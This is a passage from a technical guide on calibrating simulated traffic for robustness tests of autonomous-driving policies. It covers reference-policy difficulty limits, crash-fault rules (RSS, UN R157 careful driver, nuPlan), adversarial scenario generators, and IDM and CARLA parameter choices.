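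All five planners did worse in cautious traffic. PDM-Closed reached its goal in 17% of scenes, down from 35%. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to yielding cars that block its way, since it can neither change lanes nor negotiate.

The design of the benchmark probably adds to the effect. A planner scores zero if it fails to reach its goal, and a scene lasts only about nine seconds, so one slow car ahead can cause a zero. The simulator also removes background vehicles once they reach their own goals or crash, which should clear aggressive traffic off the road sooner. Lost time can't explain the whole effect, because at-fault collisions also rose, though only from 6 scenes to 10 for PDM-Closed. A developer who trained a policy in this cautious traffic and then tested it in the aggressive traffic would have made the test easier than the training.

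### Measuring difficulty with a reference policy

A tester therefore has to measure how hard the traffic is. The policy under test can't serve as the gauge, because a robust policy would make hard traffic look easy. The tester needs a reference policy, run in both the training traffic and the test traffic from the same starting positions. If F_ref is the share of runs in which the reference policy fails, the lower limit becomes

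F_ref(test traffic) ≥ F_ref(training traffic).

Failure should include both at-fault collisions and runs that never reach the destination, and it helps to count the two separately. A traffic jam may make driving safer but progress harder, with fewer crashes and more cars that don't reach their destination. The tester has to decide whether the test is about safety or progress.

The comparison needs enough runs. Suppose the reference policy fails in 4% of runs in training traffic and 7% in test traffic. With 200 runs in each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be noise. With 1,000 runs in each, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the tester can be fairly confident that the test traffic is harder.

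How hard a test appears depends heavily on which reference policy the tester picks. An earlier nuPlan test set, Test14-Hard, consists of the 20 scenes of each type on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. Distelzweig and colleagues object that this builds one planner's weaknesses into the benchmark, because a scene that is hard for a car that can't change lanes may be easy for one that can. In their own results, PDM-Closed lost half its score when the traffic changed from aggressive to cautious, while the self-play policy lost only a quarter. Still, all five planners scored lower in the cautious traffic. Scores that move in the same direction for two or three reference policies that work in different ways are better evidence of difficulty than a precise figure from one.

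The reference policy should also aim for about the same speed as the policy under test. The *B-GAP* result depended on the ego vehicle being slower than the traffic, and a faster car would have stayed among the aggressive drivers. Mirchevska and colleagues controlled for this by running an IDM car in the same 80 scenarios, with the same desired speed as their own policy (30 m/s) and with comfort and aggressiveness settings matched to that policy's reward. The IDM car also slowed down in the 50-car scenarios, so the traffic was probably the cause.

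### What an easier test can still find

One could object that easy tests do find faults, including some that busy traffic hides. A policy might have learned that staying put is safest, or have become so used to following other cars that it drives badly with none to follow.

The *DriveVLM-RL* results support the objection. On the empty road, DriveVLM-RL had no collisions but failed in 30% of its runs. Under the paper's rules, a run without a collision fails if the car stands almost still for more than 90 seconds or strays more than 3 m from the centre of its lane. At training density, it failed without a collision in about 23% of runs. Many of its failures in traffic may therefore have little to do with other drivers, and the tester would not know this without the empty-road test.

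Some policies in the same study barely move. VLM-RM, one of the rival methods, averaged 0.08 km/h on the test routes at training density. It had no collisions and never reached a destination. Judged by collisions alone, it was the safest of the 12 methods compared. More traffic would not necessarily expose such a policy, because any driver might be standing still in a dense enough jam, whereas a driver on an empty road has no traffic to wait for.

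An easier test is still worth running to catch problems with basic driving, which the developer can fix before spending time on harder traffic. But passing it shows only that the policy can drive in undemanding traffic.

The tester should therefore leave the easy result out of the robustness score. Averaging the success rates on the empty road and with 40 vehicles would put ChatScene-PPO ahead of DriveVLM-RL (0.55 to 0.52), even though ChatScene-PPO crashed in 80% of its runs with 40 vehicles and DriveVLM-RL crashed in 30%.

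## Why the test should not be so aggressive that fault is unclear

Harder traffic exposes more of a policy's mistakes, but it also causes crashes that are not the policy's fault. If a background vehicle swerves into the side of the ego vehicle from half a metre away, even a good driver would crash. A crash is evidence against a policy only if the policy could and should have avoided it. Very aggressive traffic adds crashes that do not meet this condition, and beyond some point the crash count mostly measures how aggressive the traffic is.

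Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that a generator of test scenarios has to raise the collision rate, but that a test is valid only if the tester can attribute the collisions to the system under test.

### How unavoidable crashes hide a difference between policies

Suppose policy A makes a mistake that leads to a crash in 1% of runs, and policy B in 4%. Both also have unavoidable crashes, at a rate that depends on the traffic. The last column of this made-up example shows how many runs per policy it takes for the gap of 3 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

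| Traffic | Unavoidable crashes | Policy A, all crashes | Policy B, all crashes | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harder than training | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | about 260 |
| Very aggressive | 20% | 21% | 24% | about 1,550 |

In the slightly harder traffic, policy B crashes three times as often as policy A. In the very aggressive traffic their crash rates are similar, and the tester needs six times as many runs to tell them apart.

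A timid policy may get the best result in very aggressive traffic because it meets fewer cars that might ram it, and more runs do not fix this. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) warn of the same danger in development, where collecting crashes with wrongly attributed responsibility leads to an overly conservative driving strategy.

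### Avoidable crashes and potentially safe scenarios

A scenario is potentially safe if at least one driver could get through it without a crash. Let C(ξ, π) be 1 if policy π crashes in scenario ξ, and 0 if it does not. The scenario is potentially safe if

C(ξ, π) = 0 for at least one π in Π,

where Π contains every policy that respects the physical limits of the car.

If a scenario starts early enough, a driver who knew the future could avoid almost any crash in it, for example by setting off two seconds later. Showing that a driver could have avoided a crash is therefore not enough to establish fault. Whether the driver should have avoided it depends on an assumption about what a driver can reasonably notice, expect and do in the time available. This assumption differs between fault rules, and some leave it out.

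### Rules based on the moment of contact

The simplest rules for assigning fault use little more than the vehicles' positions and movements when they collide. nuPlan has rules of this kind, and Distelzweig and colleagues follow them in BehaviorBench.

| Situation at the moment of contact | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) | no |
| The other vehicle is stationary | yes |
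| The other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing | yes |
| The other vehicle is behind | only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |
| Any other contact, mostly from the side | only if the ego vehicle is changing lanes |

"Ahead" means within a 60° cone in front of the ego vehicle, and "behind" means within a 30° sector at its rear. The gap must be closing at more than 0.5 m/s. The ego vehicle counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted sideways by more than 0.3 m relative to its heading. Requiring both prevents false results on curved or narrow roads. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as the ego vehicle's fault.

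These rules are quick to apply, and two testers who use them on the same crash will get the same answer. But the answer doesn't depend on whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. A policy that runs into the car ahead is at fault whether it ignored that car's brake lights from 30 m away or the car cut in 2 m ahead. The rules can also miss bad driving. If the ego vehicle pulls out in front of another car and stops, it is not at fault under the rules because it is stationary when it is hit.

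BehaviorBench's overall score can penalize a policy for crashes it could not avoid. Any collision ends the run, so a crash caused by another driver can keep the ego vehicle from reaching its goal and result in the same zero score as a crash the policy caused. To exclude crashes caused by other drivers, a tester has to use the separate at-fault collision rate.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

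Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also considers what happened before the contact. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the five common-sense rules behind it:

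- Do not hit another car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

RSS turns the rule about hitting cars from behind into a minimum distance between a follower and its leader:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

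or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the follower's speed, v_f the leader's speed and ρ the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate by up to a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_r. The leader may brake by up to b_f.

The formula describes a bad case in which the leader brakes as hard as it can and the follower speeds up until it responds. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers during its response time. The third term is the follower's braking distance, and the last is the leader's.

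If two cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the leader stops in 14.1 m. If the follower takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it covers 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s before it brakes.

| Follower's braking | Follower's braking distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.3 m | 7.75 + 21.3 − 14.1 = about 15 m |
| 4 m/s² | 32.0 m | 7.75 + 32.0 − 14.1 = about 26 m |

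A gap of 20 m is therefore safe under one assumption and unsafe under the other. If the leader braked at 8 m/s², a follower braking at 6 m/s² would stop about 5 m behind it, while one braking at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 24 km/h.

This affects how a tester describes the test traffic. The IDM cars with a headway of 1.2 s in the earlier example aim for this gap at 15 m/s. Whether they keep a safe distance depends on the braking the tester assumes. The tester should fix these values before the test and publish them with the results, because a tester who chose them afterwards could easily favour a particular policy.

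RSS has a similar minimum for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and a car is then responsible if it fails to make the proper response, such as braking or abandoning a lane change.

### The careful driver of UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. It compares such a system with a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. Xiao and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure for simulated crashes. After a policy has crashed, they run the scene again. The other car repeats its movements exactly, and the ego vehicle follows its original path, but a model of a careful driver can now slow it down. They attribute the crash to the policy if

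C(ξ, policy) = 1 and C(ξ, careful driver) = 0.

Their main model of a careful driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model, taken from the regulation. It has a reaction time of 0.75 s and brakes at up to 4 m/s² ordinarily and up to 6 m/s² in emergencies, with the braking taking a moment to build up. It responds to a car cutting in if that car is ahead of the ego vehicle, slower than it and moving towards its path, and would reach that path before the ego vehicle had passed.

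The model compares the gap with two distances. If v is the ego vehicle's speed and u the other car's speed, they are

d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

and

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7).

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when a slightly slower car moves into its lane 20 m ahead. The safe distance is about 25.3 m and the unsafe distance about 13.9 m. The model subtracts a margin of 2 m from the gap, leaving 18 m, which is 64% of the way from the safe distance to the unsafe one. It therefore brakes at 64% of its ordinary maximum of 4 m/s², or about 2.6 m/s². The RSS formula would only class the gap as safe or unsafe. A second pair of distances, based on the closing speed, raises the model's braking above 4 m/s² when a collision is close.

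The model never steers, so it can show that a crash was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable. If braking prevents the crash in the second run, the policy could have prevented it too. If braking fails, a driver might still have steered clear. Xiao and colleagues express this as

share the model avoids ≤ share avoidable by braking ≤ share avoidable in any way.

The proof assumes that the other car would have moved the same way whatever the ego vehicle did. This is true of a replayed car, but a reactive car might have moved differently if the ego vehicle had braked earlier.

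Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on which model of a careful driver the tester chooses. Xiao and colleagues checked 408 crashes in simulated city traffic against three such models. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 88.7% of the crashes, a Japanese model 79.7% and a model based on RSS 97.1%. All three avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, or about 100 crashes, some models avoided the crash and others did not.

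### Cut-ins, needless braking and replayed cars

The rules differ on who is at fault in several common situations. In the cut-ins below, the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when a car at 10 m/s moves into its lane, and it then hits the car from behind.

| Crash | Contact rules | RSS | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in 10 m ahead | ego vehicle at fault | the other car cut in too close, but the ego vehicle still had to brake | ego vehicle at fault |
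| Sudden cut-in 5 m ahead | ego vehicle at fault | other car at fault | ego vehicle not at fault |
| Ego vehicle brakes for no reason and is hit from behind | ego vehicle not at fault | car behind at fault | ego vehicle not at fault |
| Ego vehicle changes lanes into a replayed car | ego vehicle at fault | depends on the gap it left | outside the model's scope |

RSS requires a gap of about 23 m in both cut-ins, even if the follower can brake at 6 m/s². The careful driver needs only about 7 m at full braking, because the gap shrinks by 3.75 m during the reaction time and by another 3.2 m before the speeds match. So the careful driver avoids the car that cuts in 10 m ahead but hits the one that cuts in 5 m ahead.

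How the cut-in happens can change this answer. Suppose the other car takes 1.5 s to drift across, so that the gap is 12.5 m when the drift begins and would be 5 m when it ends. A careful driver who reacts to the start of the drift has enough room to brake. The positions at contact may be the same as in the sudden cut-in, so the contact rules cannot distinguish the two cases.

A driving policy can also react faster than a person. With a delay of 0.1 s and brakes that act at once, it would need only 2.6 m to avoid the slower car, so it could have avoided a crash even after the sudden cut-in at 5 m, although the careful-driver rule does not count that crash against it. A tester who wants a stricter standard can shorten the reaction time in the careful-driver model, but should then report the result as a comparison with something better than a careful human.

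Needless braking is harder to catch. The contact rules generally attribute a crash from behind to the other car, and under the RSS formula a follower must leave room for hard braking, whatever the reason. The careful-driver procedure misses it too, because the second run starts from the policy's recorded speeds and can only slow the ego vehicle further, so it can't show what would have happened without the braking. A policy that regularly brakes for shadows could cause many crashes without being found at fault in any of them. To detect this, the tester has to count hard braking with nothing in the way, or compare how often the ego vehicle is hit from behind under the policy and under a reference policy in the same scenes.

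Replayed cars cause a different difficulty because they cannot react. When one hits the back of a slowing ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is normally not at fault under all three approaches, which is reasonable. But if the ego vehicle moves into a gap that a real driver would have widened by slowing slightly, the replayed car keeps going, and the contact rules attribute the resulting crash to the ego vehicle because it was changing lanes. The cause could be a reckless lane change or the replayed car's inability to react. Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using reactive traffic to measure how a policy merges.

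### Adversarial testers that keep crashes attributable

In adversarial testing, developers train one or more background vehicles to make the ego vehicle crash. If rewarded only for causing crashes, these vehicles would learn to ram the ego vehicle. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding only certain crashes, restricting how the background vehicles drive, and checking whether a careful driver could have avoided the crashes.

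Zhang and colleagues used an attacker that drove near the tested car on a simulated three-lane motorway, and they rewarded it according to who was at fault in a crash. The attacker earned a point if the tested car caused a crash and took no evasive action, or half a point if the tested car did take evasive action. The crash didn't have to involve the attacker. If another car was at fault, the attacker lost half a point or a full point. They took the fault rules from RSS and traffic law and simplified them to cover only the moment just before the crash.

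The table gives the number of crashes in a million runs.

| Cars on the road | Tested car at fault, no attacker | Tested car at fault, one attacker | Other car at fault despite trying to avoid the crash, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 657 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 448 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 598 |

The attacker increased at-fault crashes by a factor of 11 to 23. But the other car was at fault in 36% to 47% of the crashes listed with an attacker present. The paper groups these with the tested car's crashes, although under its definitions they are the other car's fault. The reward may have encouraged these crashes, because the attacker lost half a point for each one but a full point if the tested car got away.

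Fault in the other crashes also depends on a legal choice. With 10 cars on the road, 513 of the 1,172 at-fault crashes happened when the tested car and another car moved into the middle lane from opposite sides. Zhang and colleagues consider both cars responsible, but treat the car coming from the left as mainly at fault because Chinese law requires it to yield. Counting shared responsibility separately would leave a little over half as many at-fault crashes.

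In one crash, the tested car could either hit the car in front or be hit by the car behind. It hit the car in front, partly because its training had penalized both outcomes equally and so gave it no incentive to choose the crash that would have been someone else's fault.

Liu and colleagues restricted the attackers' behaviour instead. Their hazard arbitration reward gives the attackers 10 points when the tested car crashes but takes away 10.5 if an attacker changes lanes or exceeds an acceleration limit, so one forbidden action outweighs the reward for a crash. The attackers can still brake gently or work together to put the tested car in a difficult position.

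Even gentle traffic can reveal large differences between policies. On a simulated motorway, one attacker succeeded in 48% of runs against a planner based on value iteration, which computes the best action for each state in advance, and in 1.9% of runs against a PPO policy. With two attackers, these rates rose to 76% and 2.3%.

One drawback of this approach is that an attacker that may not change lanes cannot test how a policy handles a cut-in. Gentle driving by the attackers also doesn't guarantee that the tested car is at fault in a crash. Two attackers might box it in without any sudden movement and leave it no good option. Liu and colleagues support their attribution of fault with example scenes in which the tested policy makes a visible mistake, which is weaker evidence than checking every crash.

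Xiao and colleagues check every crash for fault. Their system, CARS, repeatedly scores the surrounding cars and picks the one that poses the most relevant threat. A learned model then steers that car towards the ego vehicle and is rewarded for a sustained approach and for a collision. The reward has no term for fault, which the careful-driver procedure establishes afterwards. The high share of attributable crashes therefore seems to come from how the attacking car approaches.

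They compared CARS with three other generators. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the attacker's acceleration, sideways acceleration or change in acceleration exceeded set physical limits.

| Generator | Crashes the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided | Time steps with implausible movement |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
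| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |

STRIVE produced about 13 crashes that the careful driver would not have avoided for every one that it would have avoided. The attackers in Bezier-CAT reached an average peak acceleration of 29 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, so many of their crashes could not happen with real cars. The figure for SafeSim is much less certain than the others because it is based on only about 29 crashes.

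CARS did less well away from city streets, where the careful driver would have avoided 76.4% of its crashes on Chinese motorways and 57.5% at a German roundabout. Xiao and colleagues explain that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash when cars approach from the side. The roundabout figure may therefore reflect the limits of the fault rule as well as the severity of the attacks.

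### What optimal aggressiveness means

People often judge how aggressive test traffic is by how hard the cars brake and accelerate, or by how many crashes they cause. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots*, show that both measures can mislead. They compare the policies that control the attacking car by the starting states from which the tested car stays safe. For a car behind a lead vehicle, a state consists of the gap, the sideways offset and the two speeds.

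If Φ₁ is the set of safe states against tester 1 and Φ₂ the set against tester 2, then tester 1 is more aggressive if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂.

In other words, tester 1 makes the car unsafe in every state where tester 2 does, and in some others. So a car that is safe in a given state against tester 1, the more aggressive tester, is also safe there against tester 2. Crash rates don't guarantee this, since two testers can cause crashes in different states.

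Nobody can test every state, so Weng and colleagues accept a small error. They treat a set as almost safe after N random runs in a row that start in the set and neither leave it nor crash, where

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Here ε is the tolerated share of starting states that lead out of the set, and 1 − β is the confidence level. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this takes 917 runs.

They tried five ways of controlling a lead car, from holding a steady speed to using a neural network trained to cause rear-end crashes. The neural network caused the most crashes overall, but it was not the most aggressive tester by their definition. In one scenario, the lead car started 10 m ahead in the next lane, driving 15 m/s faster than the tested car. The neural network cut in and braked too early, and the tested car stopped in time. A simpler tester modelled on official test procedures waited longer and caused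 a crash. Neither tester's set of safe states contained the other's.

The size of an action can mislead in the same way. In one experiment, a two-legged robot withstood a 20 N sideways push in one state but fell over under a 10 N push. The equivalent in traffic would be a policy that handles a very short headway but fails at a moderately short one.

"Optimal" aggressiveness in this sense means the greatest aggressiveness, not a suitable middle level. A tester that rammed the car from every starting state would leave no safe states and would rank highest. The definition can therefore help check whether one kind of traffic is more demanding than another, but it sets no upper limit on aggressiveness.

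Weng and colleagues added their own limit to some testers, which stops the lead car from moving into the tested car's lane if the gap is 2 m or less. This still allows unavoidable crashes. If a car moves in 2.1 m ahead at the same speed and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 1.7 m during the careful driver's reaction time. By then the lead car is 4.5 m/s slower, so the careful driver cannot prevent a collision by braking equally hard.

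### Setting the upper limit

A tester could limit the share of crashes that a careful driver would also have had. For CARS in city traffic, that share was 11.3% under the Fuzzy Safety Model and 20.3% under the Japanese model, so the test would meet a 20% limit under the first model but not the second. The share also depends on the policy. A perfect policy would have only unavoidable crashes, so its share would exceed any such limit even in mild traffic.

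Unavoidable crashes per run are a better basis. Let U_ref be the share of runs in which the reference policy has a crash that the careful driver could not have avoided either. The upper limit is then

U_ref(test traffic) ≤ u_max.

The reference policy drives the whole run, as it does for the lower limit. The careful driver takes over only to check a crash that has already happened. Using the reference policy keeps the limit the same for every policy under test.

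The tester chooses u_max by judgement, based on how small a difference they want to detect. For comparing policies A and B, 1% would be a reasonable starting point. If the traffic exceeds it, the tester can make whichever setting causes the unavoidable crashes, such as very short headways, less extreme and run the reference policy again.

### Reckless drivers on real roads

Some drivers on real roads do swerve without looking, and knowing that the other driver was at fault does little to help an injured passenger. A developer therefore has good reason to test a policy among reckless drivers. Such a test can measure whether the policy brakes in time to soften an impact, whether it steers into a second car while avoiding the first, and how often its passengers would be hurt. A policy that stops reacting whenever a crash looks unavoidable would do badly, and the developer should know about it.

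But these results don't show whether the policy had overfitted to its training traffic. A policy that drives well in general would also crash often among reckless drivers, and a policy with bad habits might do no worse if most of the crashes were unavoidable. The test may also include kinds of situations that were absent from training. Its results should be reported separately, as a measure of how well the policy limits harm.

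Even in milder tests, fault rules can miss a policy's failure to anticipate trouble. Good drivers leave more room around a weaving car and stay out of its blind spot. The careful-driver procedure starts from the path and speed that the policy chose, so it can excuse a policy that put itself where no driver could avoid a crash.

Total crash counts can reveal a policy that often gets into dangerous positions without being at fault in the crashes that follow. Suppose a policy has 30 crashes in 1,000 runs, none of them attributable to it, while a reference policy has 10 in the same scenes at a similar average speed. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the first policy probably gets into dangerous positions more often. A tester should report total crashes alongside at-fault collisions, and look closely at any policy that does well on one measure and badly on the other.

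## Choosing density, headway, target speed and lateral offset

The lower limit on the reference policy's failures and the upper limit on its unavoidable crashes determine how hard the test traffic may be, but the tester still has to choose which values to enter into the simulator.

The main numbers to choose are traffic density, headway, target speed and lateral offset, and they affect one another. For example, headway determines how many cars fit on a road at a given speed, so a tester who changes only the headway or only the density can end up with emptier or slower traffic than intended.

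The example values below assume IDM cars that are 5 m long, keep a 2 m gap when stopped, and travel at 15 m/s behind a leader that holds them well below their target speed.

### Headway

Headway mostly affects the ego vehicle when it changes lanes or merges, because headway sets the gaps between the other cars. In the IDM, the desired gap at a steady speed v is s₀ + vT. Cutting the headway T from 1.5 to 1.2 s shrinks this gap from 24.5 to 20 m. If the 5 m ego vehicle pulls into the middle of the gap, it has 7.5 m in front and behind instead of 9.75 m.

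| Headway | Gap at 15 m/s | Cars per km of lane | Cars per hour | Room at each end of a merging car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | 26 m | 32 | 1,740 | 10.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 24.5 m | 34 | 1,830 | 9.75 m |
| 1.2 s | 20 m | 40 | 2,160 | 7.5 m |
| 1.0 s | 17 m | 45 | 2,450 | 6 m |
| 0.6 s | 11 m | 63 | 3,380 | 3 m |

A merge into any of these gaps is safe only if the car in front doesn't brake hard straight away. If two cars travel at 15 m/s and brake equally hard, a follower with a reaction time of 0.75 s needs a gap of at least 11.25 m. The ego vehicle has less than that in every row, and only 0.2 s of travel in front of it at a headway of 0.6 s. For a policy trained in traffic with a 1.5 s headway, a first test at 1.2 to 1.4 s seems reasonable. Headways below 1 s are more likely to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided.

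IDM cars still yield when headways are shorter. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a target speed of 30 m/s, the car behind the merging ego vehicle brakes at about 5.4 m/s² at a 1.5 s headway and 6.2 m/s² at a 1.2 s headway. A policy that mistakenly relies on other drivers to make room has less space at the shorter headway, but its strategy still works.

The headway T in the formula is shorter than the headway a tester measures, because the measured value includes the 2 m standing gap. With T set to 1.2 s, a car travelling at 15 m/s has a desired gap of 20 m, which gives a measured headway of 1.33 s. At 5 m/s, the desired gap is 8 m and the measured headway is 1.6 s. A tester who compares T directly with headways recorded from human drivers will therefore think the simulated cars follow more closely than they do, especially at low speed.

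In short scenes, the traffic may not have time to reach its new headway. Suppose an IDM car starts 24.5 m behind its leader and the tester sets T to 1.2 s. With the same acceleration and target speed as before and comfortable braking of 2 m/s², the gap is still about 21.6 m after nine seconds and averages 23 m over that time. In a recording as short as those in the Waymo collection, the ego vehicle would experience, on average, less than half of the intended change in gap.

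Letting the traffic run before the test begins avoids this. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) simulate up to 100 s of traffic before measuring. They study how a few automated cars can reduce congestion, but the warm-up would work equally well here.

### Density

Density determines how many other drivers the ego vehicle has to deal with and how long it waits for a usable gap. For identical cars of length L that all keep their desired gap, the number per kilometre of lane is

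k = 1000/(L + s₀ + vT).

At 15 m/s, this gives 34 cars per kilometre with a headway of 1.5 s and 40 with a headway of 1.2 s. If a tester adds cars to the road without changing the headway, traffic has to slow down. Solving the formula for speed gives v = (1000/k − L − s₀)/T.

| Cars per km of lane | Speed with a headway of 1.5 s | Speed with a headway of 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 15 m/s | 19 m/s |
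| 40 | 12 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 50 | 8.7 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| 68 | 5.1 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

Raising only the density, from 34 to 40 cars per kilometre, therefore cuts the speed by a fifth. The slower traffic may make the test easier than training, for the reasons given earlier. Cutting the headway at the same time keeps the traffic at 15 m/s.

Shortening only the headway has a different side effect, because the cars then take up less road. Suppose a slow leader holds 34 cars at 15 m/s on a one-kilometre ring road. With a headway of 1.2 s, they need only about 850 m, which leaves an extra 150 m of empty road in front of the leader. A policy can wait for that large gap and never use the shorter ones. If no car is holding the others up, the cars can instead spread out and drive faster.

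One way to set density in a simulator is to change the length of a closed loop. Yan and colleagues put 22 cars on a single-lane ring and vary its circumference from 230 to 270 m, giving densities of 96 to 81 cars per kilometre. The average gap between cars is only 5.5 to 7.3 m, so the traffic is congested.

On an open road, the tester sets how many cars enter per hour. Yan and colleagues use 1,500 to 2,500 on a single-lane motorway, plus 300 from a ramp. At 15 m/s, a lane with headways of 1.5 s carries only about 1,830 cars an hour, and a higher inflow produces a queue at the entrance. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, a car that can't enter because its lane is full disappears from the run. The tester should therefore report the density near the ego vehicle rather than the requested inflow.

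Yan and colleagues exclude traffic combinations totalling fewer than 1,400 cars an hour from their simulated junction because they consider them trivially light. They set this lower limit on difficulty by inspection, not with a reference policy.

### Target speed

Target speed affects how quickly background vehicles catch up with the ego vehicle and how much time it has to react. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind the space it enters. If the other car is travelling at 16.5 m/s and neither car responds, they collide after about 13 s. If it is travelling at 20 m/s instead, they collide after 4 s.

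Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so 10% more speed means 21% more distance. An increase of 5% to 10% over training is therefore a noticeable change, and a larger increase can leave the ego vehicle without time to respond to a fast car approaching from behind.

The effect of a higher target speed depends on how freely the cars can move. In dense traffic, cars barely speed up because the car ahead limits their speed, though an IDM car follows slightly more closely. On an emptier road, the cars reach the new speed but may leave a slower ego vehicle behind, as the aggressive drivers did in *B-GAP*. To keep fast cars near the ego vehicle, the tester can raise the target speed of only some cars, which then catch up with slower traffic and have to change lanes.

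Speed differences between the background vehicles matter at least as much as their average speed. If half the cars aim for 14 m/s and half for 18 m/s, there is far more overtaking than if they all aim for 16 m/s. The average is the same in both cases, so reporting only the average hides this difference.

### Lateral offset

Lateral offset affects how much room the ego vehicle has beside another car and how much warning it gets when that car starts to change lanes. A 1.9 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. Driving 0.2 m off-centre is a plausible habit and leaves 0.6 m on the nearer side. At 0.8 m, the side of the car is on the line, and any further shift puts part of the car in the next lane.

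Suppose a car drifts sideways towards the ego vehicle's lane at 0.5 m/s. If it starts from the centre of its own lane, it reaches the line after 1.6 s. If it starts 0.2 m off-centre, it takes 1.2 s, and from 0.4 m it takes 0.8 s, barely longer than the careful driver's reaction time of 0.75 s. By this rough measure, offsets above 0.4 m are too large for a fair test in a 3.5 m lane.

The limit is lower in narrow lanes. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a guide to choosing values for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, considers a 2 m wide car in a 3 m lane, which has 0.5 m on each side. An offset of 0.2 m uses 40% of that room, compared with 25% in the example above. A car drifting at 0.5 m/s would cross the remaining 0.3 m in 0.6 s. Testers who use several road types should therefore scale the offset to the room on each side of the car.

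Giving every car the same lateral offset is an easy mistake. If all the other cars on a one-way road drive 0.2 m to the right, the distances between them do not change, but those to the left of a centred ego vehicle come closer to it and those to its right move away. Drawing a separate offset for each car gives the ego vehicle a mixture of wide and narrow spaces. The direction of the offset also matters on a two-way road, because where people drive on the right, an offset to the left moves a car towards oncoming traffic.

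### Setting the values in CARLA

The settings in CARLA's Traffic Manager don't match the IDM's parameters one for one.

| Setting | How Traffic Manager takes it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Density | no setting; the user places a number of cars on the map | using the same number on a larger map |
| Headway | following distance in metres | entering seconds |
| Target speed | percentage below the speed limit; negative values mean faster | entering a positive number to speed cars up |
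| Lateral offset | distance from the centre line; positive is right, negative is left | moving the car out of its lane |

CARLA's *Traffic Manager* user guide defines the following distance as the minimum distance between stopped vehicles, and adds that it also affects the minimum between moving ones. This setting is closer to the IDM's standing gap s₀ than to its headway T. At 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 5 m in only a third of a second, and cutting the setting from 5 to 4 m does not shorten headways by 20%.

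The rest of CARLA's car-following rule is in *MotionPlanStage.cpp*. When the program detects a possible collision with a slower car ahead, it compares the available margin with a distance that grows with speed. CARLA's listed constants make this distance 2 m plus two seconds of travel, or 32 m at 15 m/s. Whether the margin is larger or smaller than that distance, the car mainly matches its leader's speed, and it makes an emergency stop once the margin falls below 0.2 m. Unlike IDM, this rule doesn't make the car settle at a chosen headway. To get traffic with headways of about 1.2 s, a tester has to run the traffic, record gaps and speeds, and adjust the setting until the measured headways are right.

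CARLA's header file *TrafficManager.h* defines the speed setting as a percentage decrease from the speed limit, so −20 means 20% faster than the limit and 20 means 20% slower. An example in the guide sets it to 80 for what it calls moderate driving, but at that setting the cars drive at a fifth of the limit, or 10 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

The example configuration for OpenCDA, a research tool that can use Traffic Manager, may also surprise users. It sets the speed percentage to −100. If OpenCDA passes this number to CARLA unchanged, the cars will aim for twice the speed limit.

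Getting the sign right is not enough, because the percentage is relative to the speed limit, not to the training traffic's speed. Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and the training cars used a setting of 30, which gave them a target speed of 42 km/h. Making traffic 10% faster means a target speed of 46.2 km/h, which needs a setting of 23. A setting of −10 would give 66 km/h, which is 57% faster than in training.

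Setting the speed explicitly is safer than relying on the default, which seems to depend on the version. The guide puts the default at 70% of the limit, whereas CARLA's source documentation lists an initial difference of 0% from the limit. The tester can instead give a car an exact speed in km/h, but setting a percentage for that car afterwards deletes the exact value, according to CARLA's *Parameters.cpp*.

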